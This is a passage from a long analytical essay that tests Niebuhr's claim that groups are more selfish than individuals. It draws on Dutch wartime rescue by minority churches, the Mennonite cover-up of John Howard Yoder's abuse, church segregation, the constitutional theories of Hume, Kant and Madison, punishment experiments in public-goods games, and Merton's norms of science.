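He gives two explanations for the result. The first, which he calls capacity, is that members of a small religious community knew one another well and had few close ties outside it, so they could organise in secret with less danger of betrayal. The second, which he calls empathy, is that their leaders depended on tolerance for their own group's survival, and so found it easier to sympathise with another group under attack. Balcells and Solomon (2020), in *Violence, Resistance, and Rescue during the Holocaust*, consider his evidence for empathy convincing. Before the war, Catholic publications in Protestant areas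 had resisted common antisemitic ideas more than those in Catholic areas had.

Christian teaching cannot explain the difference between Almelo and Borne, because Catholics in both towns were taught the same doctrine. National Protestant and Catholic leaders had also protested together against antisemitic laws, so both kinds of congregation heard the same message. But the teaching may still have been necessary. Perhaps it made many Christians willing to help, and being in a minority determined which of them could. Campbell (2021), reviewing *Protectors of Pluralism*, notes that members of majority churches often cared enough to attempt a rescue, until parishioners or neighbours reported them.

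Balcells and Solomon object that Braun measures successful evasion, not attempts at rescue. If majority churches tried as often but failed more, then minority churches were better at keeping secrets but not necessarily more generous.

Cases outside the Low Countries also show that being in the minority is not enough. Carter-Chand (2021), in *Review of Robert Braun, Protectors of Pluralism*, notes that most Christian minorities in Germany responded to their own vulnerability by aligning themselves with the Nazi state. Christian teaching was not always necessary either. Campbell mentions communist groups, also close-knit and unpopular, that hid Jews in the Netherlands. In a mainly Catholic part of Belgium, a chaplain ran a successful rescue with the help of farmers in remote places, which gave him the secrecy that a majority church usually lacked.

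Tammes (2020), reviewing *Protectors of Pluralism*, questions Braun's statistics. Braun counted a Jew as close to a minority community if at least 60% of the churches in the neighbourhood were minority churches. This measure does not show who hid whom, and members of the local majority may have saved some of the people in his data. The division into majority and minority is also hard to apply to cities. More than half of Dutch Jews lived in Amsterdam, where 22% of residents were Catholic, 21% Dutch Reformed and 35% unaffiliated. Braun also left out the date when deportations began in each place and the share of local policemen who collaborated.

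The chances of Jews in hiding could depend a good deal on local policing. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) points out that the German security police were better at finding hidden Jews in some parts of the country than in others. Limburg, a largely Catholic province in the south, was the safest. *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (JTA, 2014) reports that about 10% of the Jews who hid there were caught, roughly a third of the rate in Amsterdam. This suggests that a Catholic majority did not prevent successful hiding, but it does not refute Braun, whose claim is about differences between churches within a region.

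Braun compares congregations with other congregations, so his study does not directly test whether people behave better in a group than alone. Good Authority describes examples that come close to such a test, in which members of a minority community disagreed with a rescue but kept quiet, and even helped when asked. These people took a serious risk for outsiders that they would probably not have taken by themselves. Niebuhr could reply that a religious minority has an interest in tolerance. That may explain why its leaders sympathised with Jews, but hiding a family did little to make the hosts' church safer, and discovery could have destroyed it.

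### The Mennonite response to Yoder's abuse

The Dutch rescuers needed people who could keep a secret. Mennonite officials also kept one, about Yoder.

In *The failure to bind and loose*, an extract from her longer study in the *Mennonite Quarterly Review*, Goossen (2015) reconstructed what happened from newly available documents and interviews with 29 people. In the mid-1970s Yoder began making sexual approaches to women, many of them students or younger colleagues, and described this as research into intimacy between Christians. Two mental health professionals who later worked with him believed he had violated more than a hundred women.

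Marlin Miller, the president of the Indiana seminary where Yoder taught, knew about some of this before the end of the decade and argued with Yoder in private for years. The seminary made Yoder resign in 1984 but did not disclose why, and he went on teaching at the University of Notre Dame. Church authorities began formal discipline only in 1992, after a group of women jointly brought complaints. The authorities suspended his credentials as a minister, and a local newspaper reported the story. By then, officials had kept the matter from most church members for well over a decade. Young Anabaptist Radicals' *Mennonite Women's Posse* describes Goossen's study as a record of institutional complicity from the late 1970s through a four-year attempt to rehabilitate Yoder, which ended in 1996 when officials encouraged him to return to teaching and writing.

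Yoder complained that his accusers had not come to him in person, the first step in "binding and loosing". Goossen's title refers to the failure of that process. A woman who confronted him privately would have faced a man who could present her objection as a theological disagreement. Private conversation also kept each woman from learning about the others, and thirty complaints would have been much harder than one to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Because the aim was to win the offender back, officials spent years on Yoder's views and prospects and much less time on the women.

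The process also suited the seminary, because its leaders could tell themselves they were following scripture while they avoided a scandal about the most admired Mennonite thinker of his time. His work had made pacifism respectable among other theologians. Professional bodies have protected their members in similar ways, but exposure was especially threatening to a church that presented its common life as an alternative to the violence of the world.

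Most of the evidence concerns what officials did in their roles, and nobody knows how Miller would have acted if a friend had told him the same things about a stranger. Many of the women were also Mennonites, so this is not simply a case of a group mistreating outsiders. The case still counts against Yoder's claim that correction within the church makes it an exception to Niebuhr's thesis. The officials were educated, strongly committed to nonviolence, and had a detailed procedure for dealing with wrongdoing, but their loyalty to the church led them to protect it in ways that harmed the women.

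The women who finally forced the church to act belonged to the same tradition. They succeeded by comparing their experiences and complaining jointly, which the private procedure had discouraged. In *Mennonite Bodies, Sexual Ethics*, Goossen writes that Mennonite organisations were long insensitive to the harm of sexual abuse but now promote policies to prevent it.

### Racial division in American churches

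The Yoder case involved one man's abuse and the response of a fairly small number of officials, while racial division has involved millions of American Christians. Racial division also concerns the kind of group pride that the New Testament tells the church to overcome.

Pyne, who holds that Niebuhr neglected this teaching, cites the story of Pentecost in Acts as well as the passage in Ephesians about "one new man". At Pentecost, people from many regions hear the apostles in their own languages, so language unites the nations it had divided at the tower of Babel. Pyne also reads Paul's later instructions as rules for how a community of several peoples should live, rather than as advice for private improvement, because nobody can share, forgive or settle a quarrel alone. He expects pride to persist in the church because believers still sin, but thinks Christians should always find it scandalous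 there.

Pyne also draws on the Croatian theologian Miroslav Volf, who wrote about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Volf argues that faith should give people some distance from their own culture, leaving room to learn from others. He compares reconciliation to an embrace, in which a person opens his arms to invite someone in and then closes them gently enough not to crush them. Like baptism as Yoder understood it, this would weaken collective egoism.

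The American record is mostly one of failure. In the late eighteenth century, white officials at a Methodist church in Philadelphia tried to move Black worshippers during prayer, and Richard Allen and Absalom Jones led a walkout. Allen later founded the African Methodist Episcopal Church. In 1845 white Baptists in the South formed their own convention after a dispute about whether slaveholders could serve as missionaries. In 1995 the convention apologised for its support of slavery. In the 1950s Niebuhr urged the evangelist Billy Graham to preach more about racism. Pyne reports Niebuhr's observation that revivals flourished alongside racism in the South.

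The National Congregations Study, an American survey, found that the share of congregations that were multiracial rose from 6% in 1998 to 16% in 2018–19. It counted a congregation as multiracial if no racial group made up more than 80% of its people, a fairly undemanding standard that more than four in five congregations still did not meet.

These percentages compare churches with one another and with their own past, but they don't compare how churchgoers mix at church with how the same people mix elsewhere, such as at work. They also don't distinguish between causes of separation. Black Christians often founded their own churches because white ones humiliated them or denied them authority, and immigrants may want to worship in their own language. A separate church isn't necessarily hostile to outsiders, and a mixed congregation can still leave all the important decisions to its white members.

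Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a strong form of Pyne's view. He says that people should be able to see a difference between those in the church and those outside it, yet he opens his article by observing that the church has rarely had a distinctive voice in American social debates. His argument establishes what Paul asked of Christians, and it gives a reason to criticise a segregated church by its own standards, as Black Christians have long done. But those standards have not usually been enough to change white congregations when change might put members, money or a minister's job at risk.

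Meade suggests why even a church with radical principles may do little. He says that members of his own Anabaptist tradition in North America and Europe are often white and middle-class, so they know poverty and racism mainly as ideas. They can then use pacifism to keep a moral distance from violent institutions while still benefiting from them. He adds that the early Anabaptists, by contrast, were victims of the authorities' violence.

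### What the better and worse cases have in common

Churches did worst when the people in charge had most to lose. Wealthy slaveholders helped lead the Quakers during their long delay, and the Mennonite officials who investigated Yoder were responsible for the institution that a scandal would damage. The Quakers changed course after other people gained control of the Yearly Meeting. In a 1928 article that Pyne quotes, Niebuhr wrote that the majority group seems the most bigoted simply because it can indulge its arrogance more freely. This fits Braun's findings about prewar Catholic publications and implies that a church's conduct may depend as much on whether it is in the local majority as on its creed.

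Contact with the people at risk also helped. Carter-Chand reports that Jews were more likely to survive when they already had dealings with members of isolated minorities, such as doctors and patients or shopkeepers and customers. Woolman's visits got Quakers to discuss slavery with each other instead of leaving it to distant committees, though the visits did not give enslaved people a voice in the meeting.

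Loyalty among members appears in both the best and the worst cases. It kept reluctant Dutch parishioners from informing on the people their neighbours were sheltering, but it also kept Mennonite officials from warning women about Yoder. Quakers disciplined abolitionists in 1718 and slaveholders in 1776. A strong norm makes members act together, but what they do depends on who sets the norm and whom they think it protects.

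These conditions are plausible, but four cases cannot prove them, particularly since writers usually choose such cases because of how they ended. The Quakers are famous because they gave up slavery early, and Yoder's case is famous because the cover-up failed. Writers are much less likely to choose a church that quietly did right or successfully hid its wrongdoing. The conclusion also depends on the date, since an observer who studied Philadelphia Yearly Meeting in 1738 would have counted it in Niebuhr's favour.

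Braun's research deserves more weight than the other historical cases because his records include Jews who lived near churches that saved no one. But he acknowledges that his testimonies over-represent winners and survivors, and people he met while working in archives hinted that some institutions had discarded material that did not suit the national story. The National Congregations Study also includes both ordinary and notable congregations, but it measures who attends them and has little data on how they treat outsiders. A comparable study of Quakers would start with every yearly meeting on both sides of the Atlantic, including London, where Friends condemned the slave trade in principle in 1713 but let members continue to take part in it.

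## Institutions that make selfish people act well

Philadelphia Quakers freed most of their slaves once the Yearly Meeting was ready to disown anyone who refused, which suggests that a group's rules can matter as much as its beliefs. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, with some means of enforcement, that shapes what people do whatever their motives. Several eighteenth-century writers argued that good institutions can make selfish people behave decently. If they were right, a group may treat people better than its members' motives would suggest.

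### Governing knaves and devils

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), defended the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. He did not think this was true of most people, but he gave two reasons why it was still a sound rule for politics. First, concern for his honour restrains a man who acts alone, but a man who acts with his party can count on its approval and soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so if self-interest sways most of the members, the whole assembly acts as if none of them cared about the public.

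Hume's remark about honour came close to Niebuhr's thesis almost two centuries earlier. But Hume drew a more hopeful conclusion, that a constitution could divide power so that each body, in pursuing its own interest, would also serve the public.

Hume's example was the House of Commons. It controlled taxation, so it could have taken the Crown's powers one at a time by attaching conditions to every grant of money. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many offices and honours to give to individual members, and most members would have lost out if the Crown were defeated. Their selfishness therefore kept the House from taking more power. Hume knew his opponents called this influence corruption, and he defended only a moderate amount of it.

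The German philosopher Immanuel Kant made a bolder claim in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay. He wrote that even "a race of devils" (many translations have "a nation of devils") could organise a state if they were intelligent. He was answering people who said that a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil wants laws to protect him but secretly hopes to exempt himself from them. A devil with property, for example, wants a law against theft but would also like to steal. The state must set the devils' selfish aims against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had none. A person in this state would be "a good citizen even if not a morally good person".

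Kant's devils still need somebody to catch thieves, and a devil who joins the police will take bribes. A second devil might watch the first, but he can take bribes too. Kant thought a good constitution could solve such problems, but he did not describe one in any detail.

Alexander Hamilton had already borrowed Hume's words about knaves by the time Americans were debating whether to adopt their present constitution. During that debate, James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He argued that a government of human beings must be able to control the people and must also control itself. Madison considered elections the main safeguard, but he wanted others in case they failed.

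### Dividing power

Madison's best-known safeguard was to give officials both the means and a personal motive to resist each other. In his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Suppose a mayor wants to give her brother a contract to build a road. If she alone decides, only her conscience can stop her. If the council must approve the money and an auditor must approve the accounts, she needs their help. Even a selfish auditor has reason to expose her if doing so will make his reputation and she can neither dismiss him nor cut his salary. Madison insisted on this kind of independence so that officials could resist each other. He also wanted to divide power between the states and the national government, and to split the legislature into two houses because it would otherwise be stronger than the other branches.

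The arrangement fails if the mayor, the council and the auditor share the profits. It also does little for outsiders whose losses benefit everyone in office.

Madison had another safeguard against majorities that oppress minorities. In a large country with many interests and religious sects, no single interest is likely to command a majority, so people have to form coalitions. He expected these coalitions could seldom agree on anything except justice and the general good. He thought Rhode Island, on its own, would suffer one oppressive majority after another.

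Niebuhr was probably right that love weakens as a community grows, but Madison relied on rivalry, and large communities have plenty of it. Madison's argument, like the analysis of Condorcet's theorem, supports including people who do not share the majority's interest.

However, rivalry protects only people who can take part in it. The constitution that Madison defended counted three fifths of enslaved people towards their states' seats in Congress, but they could not vote. So officials could pursue their ambitions without pleasing them, and a coalition could leave slavery alone without losing their support.

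### Binding promises and exposing conduct

Institutions can also penalize people for breaking a promise. Suppose that each side in Wildschut and Insko's prisoner's dilemma first deposits 30 credits with a third party, who keeps the deposit of any side that competes. Each side now does better by cooperating, whatever the other side does. If the other side cooperates, it gets 60 credits by cooperating and 50 by competing, down from 80. If the other side competes, it gets 20 by cooperating and 10 by competing, down from 40.

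The deposit deals with fear as well as greed, because each side knows that the other would lose by competing. Groups may need such arrangements more than individuals do, since groups in the experiments trusted each other's promises less. Citizens can usually rely on courts to hold the deposit, but nations often have no one they would trust with it. Binding promises can also hurt outsiders. Two firms could use a deposit to punish whichever cuts its prices first, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

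Exposure works by letting people see conduct that they can then punish or refuse to support. In an essay in Econlib's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume called a free press essential to Britain's mixed government. He thought it less dangerous than the speeches of ancient demagogues, because a person reads a pamphlet "alone and coolly" and cannot catch the passion of a crowd.

The effect of exposure depends on who is watching. The women in the Southampton experiment became more competitive when their own side was watching. Hume's party man behaves badly in full view of his party, which approves. Exposure protects outsiders when the audience includes them or people who will defend them, and can act on what it learns. Scientists who check a rival's results are an audience of this kind.

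### Paying for punishment

Promises and publicity often work only because someone is willing to punish. Economists study this with a game in which four people each get 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. After seeing what everyone contributed, players can spend tokens on fines, and each token they spend takes three from the person they fine.

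| | Each of the first three ends with | The fourth ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | 32 |
| The fourth withholds all 20 tokens | 24 | 44 |
| The fourth withholds, and the other three spend 2 tokens each on fines | 22 | 26 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |

The fourth player gains 12 tokens by withholding, since he ends with 44 instead of 32. The fines then cost him 18, which leaves him 6 tokens worse off than if he had contributed. A player who expects these fines has a selfish reason to contribute.

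But each of the other players also has a selfish reason to leave the fining to someone else. A player who pays for fines ends with 22 tokens, while one who lets the others do it keeps 24. If only two players pay, the free rider ends with 32, the same as if he had contributed, so the fines barely deter him. If none of the three pays, he keeps his 44.

Playing again does not entirely solve this problem. If the fines persuade the free rider to contribute in the next round, each of the others gains 8 tokens, more than the 2 they spent on fines, but a player who spent nothing gains the same 8. In the last round, a selfish player will not pay for fines, because there is no later cooperation to secure. If everyone knows this, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute in that round, so fines in the round before cannot secure any later cooperation either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier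 round, so intelligent devils who knew when the game would end, and knew that the others were devils too, would neither contribute nor punish.

A group can tax its members to pay an enforcer instead of relying on volunteers. The enforcer then has power over everyone else, which brings back Madison's problem of making a government control itself.

### Experiments with fines

Real people punish much more than selfish players would. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play this game with the same payoffs and the same price for fines. They formed new groups every round, so nobody who paid to fine a free rider would meet him again. Even so, about 84% of the students fined someone at least once, and roughly three quarters of the fines went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. Contributions rose when fines were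 possible and fell when they were not. In an earlier experiment, Fehr and Gächter kept the same people together, and by the last round with fines most of them contributed everything they had.

These results support the institutional argument, but they do not show that institutions work in a group made up only of knaves. The students who paid for fines lost money, and the benefit of the improved behaviour went to the fined student's later partners. Those who paid may have acted from anger rather than generosity, but they did not act for private gain. The system could work with selfish free riders in it because enough of the other students were not selfish.

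People also come to prefer living under sanctions. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose before each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that allowed neither. Only about a third began in the group with sanctions. Contributions in the other group collapsed, and by the end almost everyone was in the group with sanctions and contributing nearly all their tokens. This is close to what Kant expected of his devils, who accept laws because they do better with them. But the participants could see how much each group earned and could move at no cost, whereas citizens of a badly governed country can seldom see how people fare elsewhere, or move there, so easily.

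*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 effect sizes from 76 papers. Rewards increased cooperation by an average of 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. If cooperation follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 means that the average person who faced punishment cooperated more than about three quarters of the people who didn't face it.

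Incentives worked better when people had to pay to give them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, because people who see others pay to fine or reward someone are more likely to believe that those others care about the group. Punishment was also more effective when the same people stayed together than when they changed groups or played only once, which is encouraging for lasting communities. The researchers had expected incentives from a central authority to work less well than incentives from fellow members, but found no difference. A paid enforcer may therefore do as well as volunteers, at least when the experimenter has ensured that the enforcer is honest.

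Balliet and colleagues stress that an effective incentive may still be wasteful. In the example above, the group ends with 128 tokens if everyone contributes, 116 if one person withholds, and 92 after the fines. The fines cost the group 24 tokens, twice as much as the free riding did, so they are worth it only if they improve behaviour for more than two rounds.

### When people punish those who contribute

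The same rules have very different effects in different places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with fines in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, people mostly fined free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also spent a good deal fining people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Where this was common, fines did little or nothing to raise contributions. Such fines were more common in societies where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating, and where the rule of law was weak.

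Some of these fines may have been revenge. A free rider who has lost tokens cannot be sure who fined him, but he may guess that it was one of the generous players. Other players may resent people whose generosity makes them look stingy. In either case, spiteful people could impose fines as easily as public-spirited ones. The Quakers who disowned abolitionists in 1718 also used a penalty against members whose standards were higher than their own.

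Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2022), in *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, review 93 studies, including 20 in which players could retaliate against punishment. Players reduced someone else's earnings in 14% of these decisions, and on average destroyed 5% of what they could have destroyed. Retaliation is therefore a real drawback of letting members punish each other, but in most of these experiments it stayed limited. The review leaves out games with no chance to retaliate, such as the one Herrmann and colleagues used, so it does not show how common fines against contributors are in general.

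The evidence as a whole suggests that sanctions depend on broad agreement about what deserves punishment. When people share such a norm, a few fines can protect cooperative people from exploitation and keep them cooperating, but otherwise the power to fine becomes another source of conflict. This counts against the claim that institutions work regardless of people's motives.

### Whether restraint is virtue

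Niebuhr could accept all the evidence that fines work and still reply that restraining selfish people does not make them virtuous. A factory owner who stops polluting a river because of inspectors may care no more about the people downstream than he did before. If so, he will pollute again when the inspectors leave. Similarly, contributions fell when Fehr and Gächter took away the power to fine. Kant conceded the point when he distinguished a good citizen from a good person.

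Sanctions may even weaken the better motives people already have. Balliet and colleagues cite research suggesting that incentives can make people trust each other less, because they suspect that others cooperate only to avoid a fine. Incentives can also lead people to treat an ethical decision as a business decision. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

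Kant believed that the influence usually runs the other way, and that living under a good constitution makes people morally better. This is plausible over a longer period than a laboratory session. Someone who grows up where officials refuse bribes may come to find bribery shameful, though he would not have if everyone around him paid bribes. The day-care study is compatible with Kant's claim, since a small fine for picking up a child late is very different from a trusted legal system.

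Restraint can count against Niebuhr's claim that groups must behave worse than individuals, but not against his claim that they are more selfish. The people downstream mostly want clean water, and an institution that reliably provides it has given them what they are owed. If the factory's managers would have polluted the river had each been free to decide alone, the restrained company treats outsiders better than its members would.

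Restraint also affects Niebuhr's initial comparison of moral individuals with immoral nations. Private citizens are decent to their neighbours partly because they live among police, courts and people who will remember what they did, whereas no police force has authority over a nation. Some of the difference Niebuhr saw may therefore come from how much each is restrained, and a citizen as free from punishment as a nation might behave much as nations do.

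A group can also choose its own restraints. A man who hands his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking has recognised a weakness and acted on it. Similarly, a company that invites independent inspectors before any law requires them, or a state that lets foreigners sue it in its own courts, shows some of the self-criticism that Niebuhr thought groups lacked. The motive may be commercial, but need not be. The best evidence would be a group that kept such a rule after it became expensive.

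### Rules that make a group more dangerous

Niebuhr's other likely reply is more serious, because it concerns conduct as well as motives. Rules that stop members from cheating each other may make the group more effective against outsiders. In the contribution game, the fund affects only the players. Suppose instead that the tokens pay for fishing boats, and that each token contributed also deprives a neighbouring village of one token's worth of fish. A player who selfishly withholds his tokens then spares the village that loss. If nobody contributes, the village loses nothing, but if fines persuade all four players to contribute everything, the group gains 48 tokens and the village loses 80.

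Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested a similar situation in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010). Groups spent money to compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning rose with its share of the total spending. Groups spent more than was good for them even without punishment, and they spent still more when members could punish each other. Punishment makes a group richer in the usual game, but here it made both sides poorer because members used it to get one another to spend more on the contest.

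People may also harm outsiders more readily than members of their own group, even when they gain nothing by it. Across the games that Karakostas and colleagues reviewed, participants destroyed more of outsiders' earnings.

Even the origins of good institutions can involve hostility to outsiders. Kant wrote in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* that if quarrels at home did not drive a people to accept common laws, the threat of war from their neighbours would. Niebuhr similarly traced the unity of the United States to its war against Britain, although Americans liked to think they had created their nation by later agreeing on a constitution.

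This reply shows only that the benefits of good rules go first to the people the rules cover. Courts, audits and a free press can still help foreigners as well as citizens, and a disorderly country can badly harm its neighbours. To protect the village, the fishermen's institution would have to give the villagers a vote, a right to compensation or the power to impose their own fines.

### Niebuhr's defence of democracy

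Niebuhr himself accepted part of the institutional argument. In 1932 he said that justice between groups depends on power as well as persuasion. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr (1944) went further and defended democracy as a way to control selfishness. He wrote that the human capacity for justice makes democracy possible, but "man's inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary".

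He took his title from a saying in Luke's gospel. The "children of darkness" recognise no law beyond their own will and interest, and are shrewd because they understand how strong self-interest is. The "children of light" believe that self-interest should obey a higher law, but are foolish because they underestimate its strength, even in themselves. Niebuhr wanted the children of light to learn from their enemies how to "beguile, deflect, harness and restrain self-interest" without approving of it.

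Niebuhr used this idea against several other thinkers. Thomas Hobbes and Martin Luther thought people so unruly that only a strong government could keep the peace. Niebuhr replied that they should have been just as pessimistic about rulers, because power tempts them to greater injustice. Adam Smith had expected a free market to make self-interest serve the general good. Niebuhr thought large companies had used Smith's theory to escape political control, although Smith distrusted them. Marxists expected selfishness to fade once the community owned all property, so they had no defence against the officials who would manage it. Niebuhr concluded that any concentration of economic or political power needs a check, and that citizens would have to keep adjusting the balance of power. He called democracy a method of finding "proximate solutions for insoluble problems".

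Some of this is close to Madison. Niebuhr credited him with seeing that factions were inevitable, but thought he had tried too hard to limit them, since democracy cannot work without parties. Niebuhr observed that a variety of classes helps keep the conflict between rich and poor from becoming critical, and that poor voters in the healthier democracies had used the ballot to limit the power of the rich. But checks that prevent injustice can also prevent a government from remedying it. Niebuhr wrote that in Germany before Hitler, every group could stop the others but none was strong enough to govern.

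Niebuhr disagreed with Kant's claim that even a nation of intelligent devils could establish a state. He thought that consistently selfish people would wreck any democracy, because it requires some decent regard for the needs of others, and that only a tyrant could keep order among them. External checks therefore depend on some moral restraint within people. The experiments support Niebuhr on this point. Fines kept contributions high because many participants would pay to punish a stranger, but the same fines achieved much less where people often used them against contributors.

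He did not think more idealism was enough to supply this restraint. He believed some of the worst dangers to democracy came from sincere idealists who could not see how their own interests shaped their ideals. In his view, democracy mainly needed humility from religion, because humility lets people hold a conviction firmly and still suspect that it serves their own interests.

Niebuhr softened his thesis about nations but kept it. He still called them more consistently selfish than individuals, but said that some moral restraint affects even their conduct. He also thought that democratic institutions allow "sensitive minorities" to act as a nation's conscience, and that the Soviet Union was more self-righteous because it lacked such institutions. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, such critics had rarely prevailed. By 1944 he described institutions that could give a group some power of self-criticism,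 which concedes more than saying that institutions can restrain a group.

Niebuhr was much less hopeful about relations between nations, where no common government could enforce the rules. Kant had expected trade to push states towards peace, but Niebuhr pointed out that growing interdependence had been followed by two world wars. He considered a balance of power "a kind of managed anarchy" that would eventually break down. He thought order would have to begin with an agreement among the strongest countries, which might then become tyrants. He hoped they would be unable to reach a settlement in Europe and Asia without including smaller nations, which would gain some constitutional means to defend their rights. He expected those means to be inadequate, so he thought weaker nations would also have to depend on the conscience of the strong, and on critics within the great powers willing to question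 their own country.

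## Norms in science and the professions

Niebuhr thought that outside checks work only if people already have some self-restraint. Scientists and professionals try to create this restraint in each other by teaching norms to newcomers and punishing colleagues who break them. If they succeed, an ambitious or greedy person who joins a laboratory or a hospital may treat outsiders more honestly than he would alone. But these groups also have incomes, reputations and powerful patrons to protect, and their norms may serve those interests instead of outsiders.

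### Merton's four norms of science

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that he thought scientists share:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by the evidence and not by the race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes it. Scientific careers should likewise be open to anyone with the ability.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone. A discoverer can claim recognition but may not keep the result secret.
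- Disinterestedness: scientists conduct and report their work as the search for knowledge requires, even when something else would suit them better.
- Organised scepticism: scientists hold back judgement until they have tested a claim by evidence and logic, including claims that a church or government treats as beyond question.

Merton saw no satisfactory evidence that science attracts people of unusual integrity. He thought scientists were set apart by "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". A chemist may want knowledge, fame or a professorship, but inventing a result is a risky way to get any of them, because other experts will check her work and her rivals would be glad to expose her. After some years in science, she may also feel guilty at the thought of cheating. Merton thought scientists follow the norms partly to avoid sanctions and partly because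 they believe the norms are right.

The norms of science are a good answer to Niebuhr's claim that groups lack self-criticism. A scientist can make a career out of finding her colleagues' mistakes, whereas nations tend to treat their critics as disloyal.

But Merton was too confident about how well the checking works. In *What Is Ethical Research?*, Christensen, Freese and Miguel (2019) consider his claim of a "virtual absence of fraud" in science perhaps the most dated part of his essay. They cite the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who committed fraud repeatedly and compared working with nobody watching him to having a cookie jar on his desk.

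Merton was more cautious about cases where science competes with other loyalties. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country in the war. Scientists on both sides then accused the enemy's researchers of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton observed that anyone who condemns nationalist bias in science is appealing to universalism, even if he is guilty of it himself. That is true, but Niebuhr described much the same hypocrisy in nations, and many of these men put their country before science.

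Merton's norms mainly protect outsiders from false claims, so a community can be scrupulous about evidence and still give little thought to the people its discoveries may harm. In 1915 Haber directed Germany's first large attack with chlorine gas, and his chemistry was sound. Merton later wrote in a footnote to his essay that the bombing of Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work.

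### Whether scientists follow these norms

The American researcher Ian Mitroff doubted that scientists are disinterested or that they ought to be. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he spent three and a half years following 42 prominent scientists who studied lunar rocks. He concluded that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm that scientists also accept. They judge claims partly by who makes them, keep findings to themselves for a while, pursue their own interests, and defend their own theories while doubting everyone else's.

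Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually all the scientists he spoke to laughed at the idea of a dispassionate, unbiased observer. One told him that bias serves science well, because without it many sides of an argument would never be heard. Another said that scientists do not consciously falsify evidence but unconsciously give less weight to data that count against them. The same scientist thought that people without commitment would lack the energy to overcome the physical and bureaucratic difficulties of collecting data on the moon. He added, however, that experimenters can do good work without being committed to a theory.

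If the moon scientists were right, a scientific community can be fairer than its members, as in Fricker's debating society, where the members' prejudices cancel out. But prejudices cancel out only when they differ. Two geologists with rival theories of the moon's origin will find each other's errors, but neither has much reason to look for errors in the case for funding more moon missions, which both want.

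In *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries tested how far scientists accept both sets of norms. They surveyed researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and 3,247 responded, about half of those invited. Respondents rated the six counter-norms, Merton's four norms and two additional norms: that scientists should govern themselves and that they should judge work by quality instead of quantity. For each, respondents said how far scientists ought to behave that way, how far they did so themselves, and how far other scientists typically did.

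Christensen and colleagues report that about 90% of the researchers endorsed the norms more strongly than the counter-norms, and 60–70% said that their own behaviour fitted the norms better. But only 5–10% thought this was true of other scientists, while 60–75% thought that others mostly followed the counter-norms. Researchers at for-profit firms endorsed and followed the norms less than academics did. Researchers who described their field as highly competitive were also much less attached to the norms.

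These researchers cannot all be right about both themselves and their colleagues. Christensen and colleagues put more trust in what people say about others. They point out that economists who study corruption ask business owners what bribes similar firms pay, since few owners would admit to paying any themselves. A survey of more than 11,000 researchers, described by Neuroscience News, is also good evidence that scientists overrate their own conduct. In it, 44% said they followed good research practice better than their peers, and only 1% said they followed it less well.

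But scientists can also be too pessimistic about their colleagues. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that researchers underestimated how many people in their discipline had ever posted their data or code online. The share of scientists who follow Merton's norms probably lies between what they report of themselves and what they report of each other. Too much pessimism can do harm, because people who believe that everyone else cuts corners may decide that honesty would put them at too great a disadvantage. The women in the Southampton experiment competed partly because they assumed that their partners wanted them to.

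Merton's norms may also depend on individual character more than he suggested. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, asked 3,050 researchers about practices such as citing papers they had not read, or excluding data after checking how this would change the result. Researchers who were more committed to universalism and organised scepticism admitted to fewer of these practices. Those who felt more pressure to publish admitted to more, but this link was slightly weaker among those who endorsed universalism. All these associations were small, and the participants were volunteers reporting on themselves. Still, if the norms controlled everyone equally, it would make little difference how strongly each researcher believed in them.

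These surveys show that scientists share a standard for judging their own profession, and that most of them think it falls short of that standard. They don't show whether scientists are more honest at work than at home, which is the comparison Niebuhr's thesis requires.

### How competition for credit can help

Communism is the norm that scientists most openly qualify. In *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, Bray and von Storch (2014) surveyed 286 climate scientists, about 7% of those they contacted. Most thought it unacceptable to hide information that might matter to other scientists, but were divided on whether they had a right to keep initial findings secret until they could publish them and get the credit.

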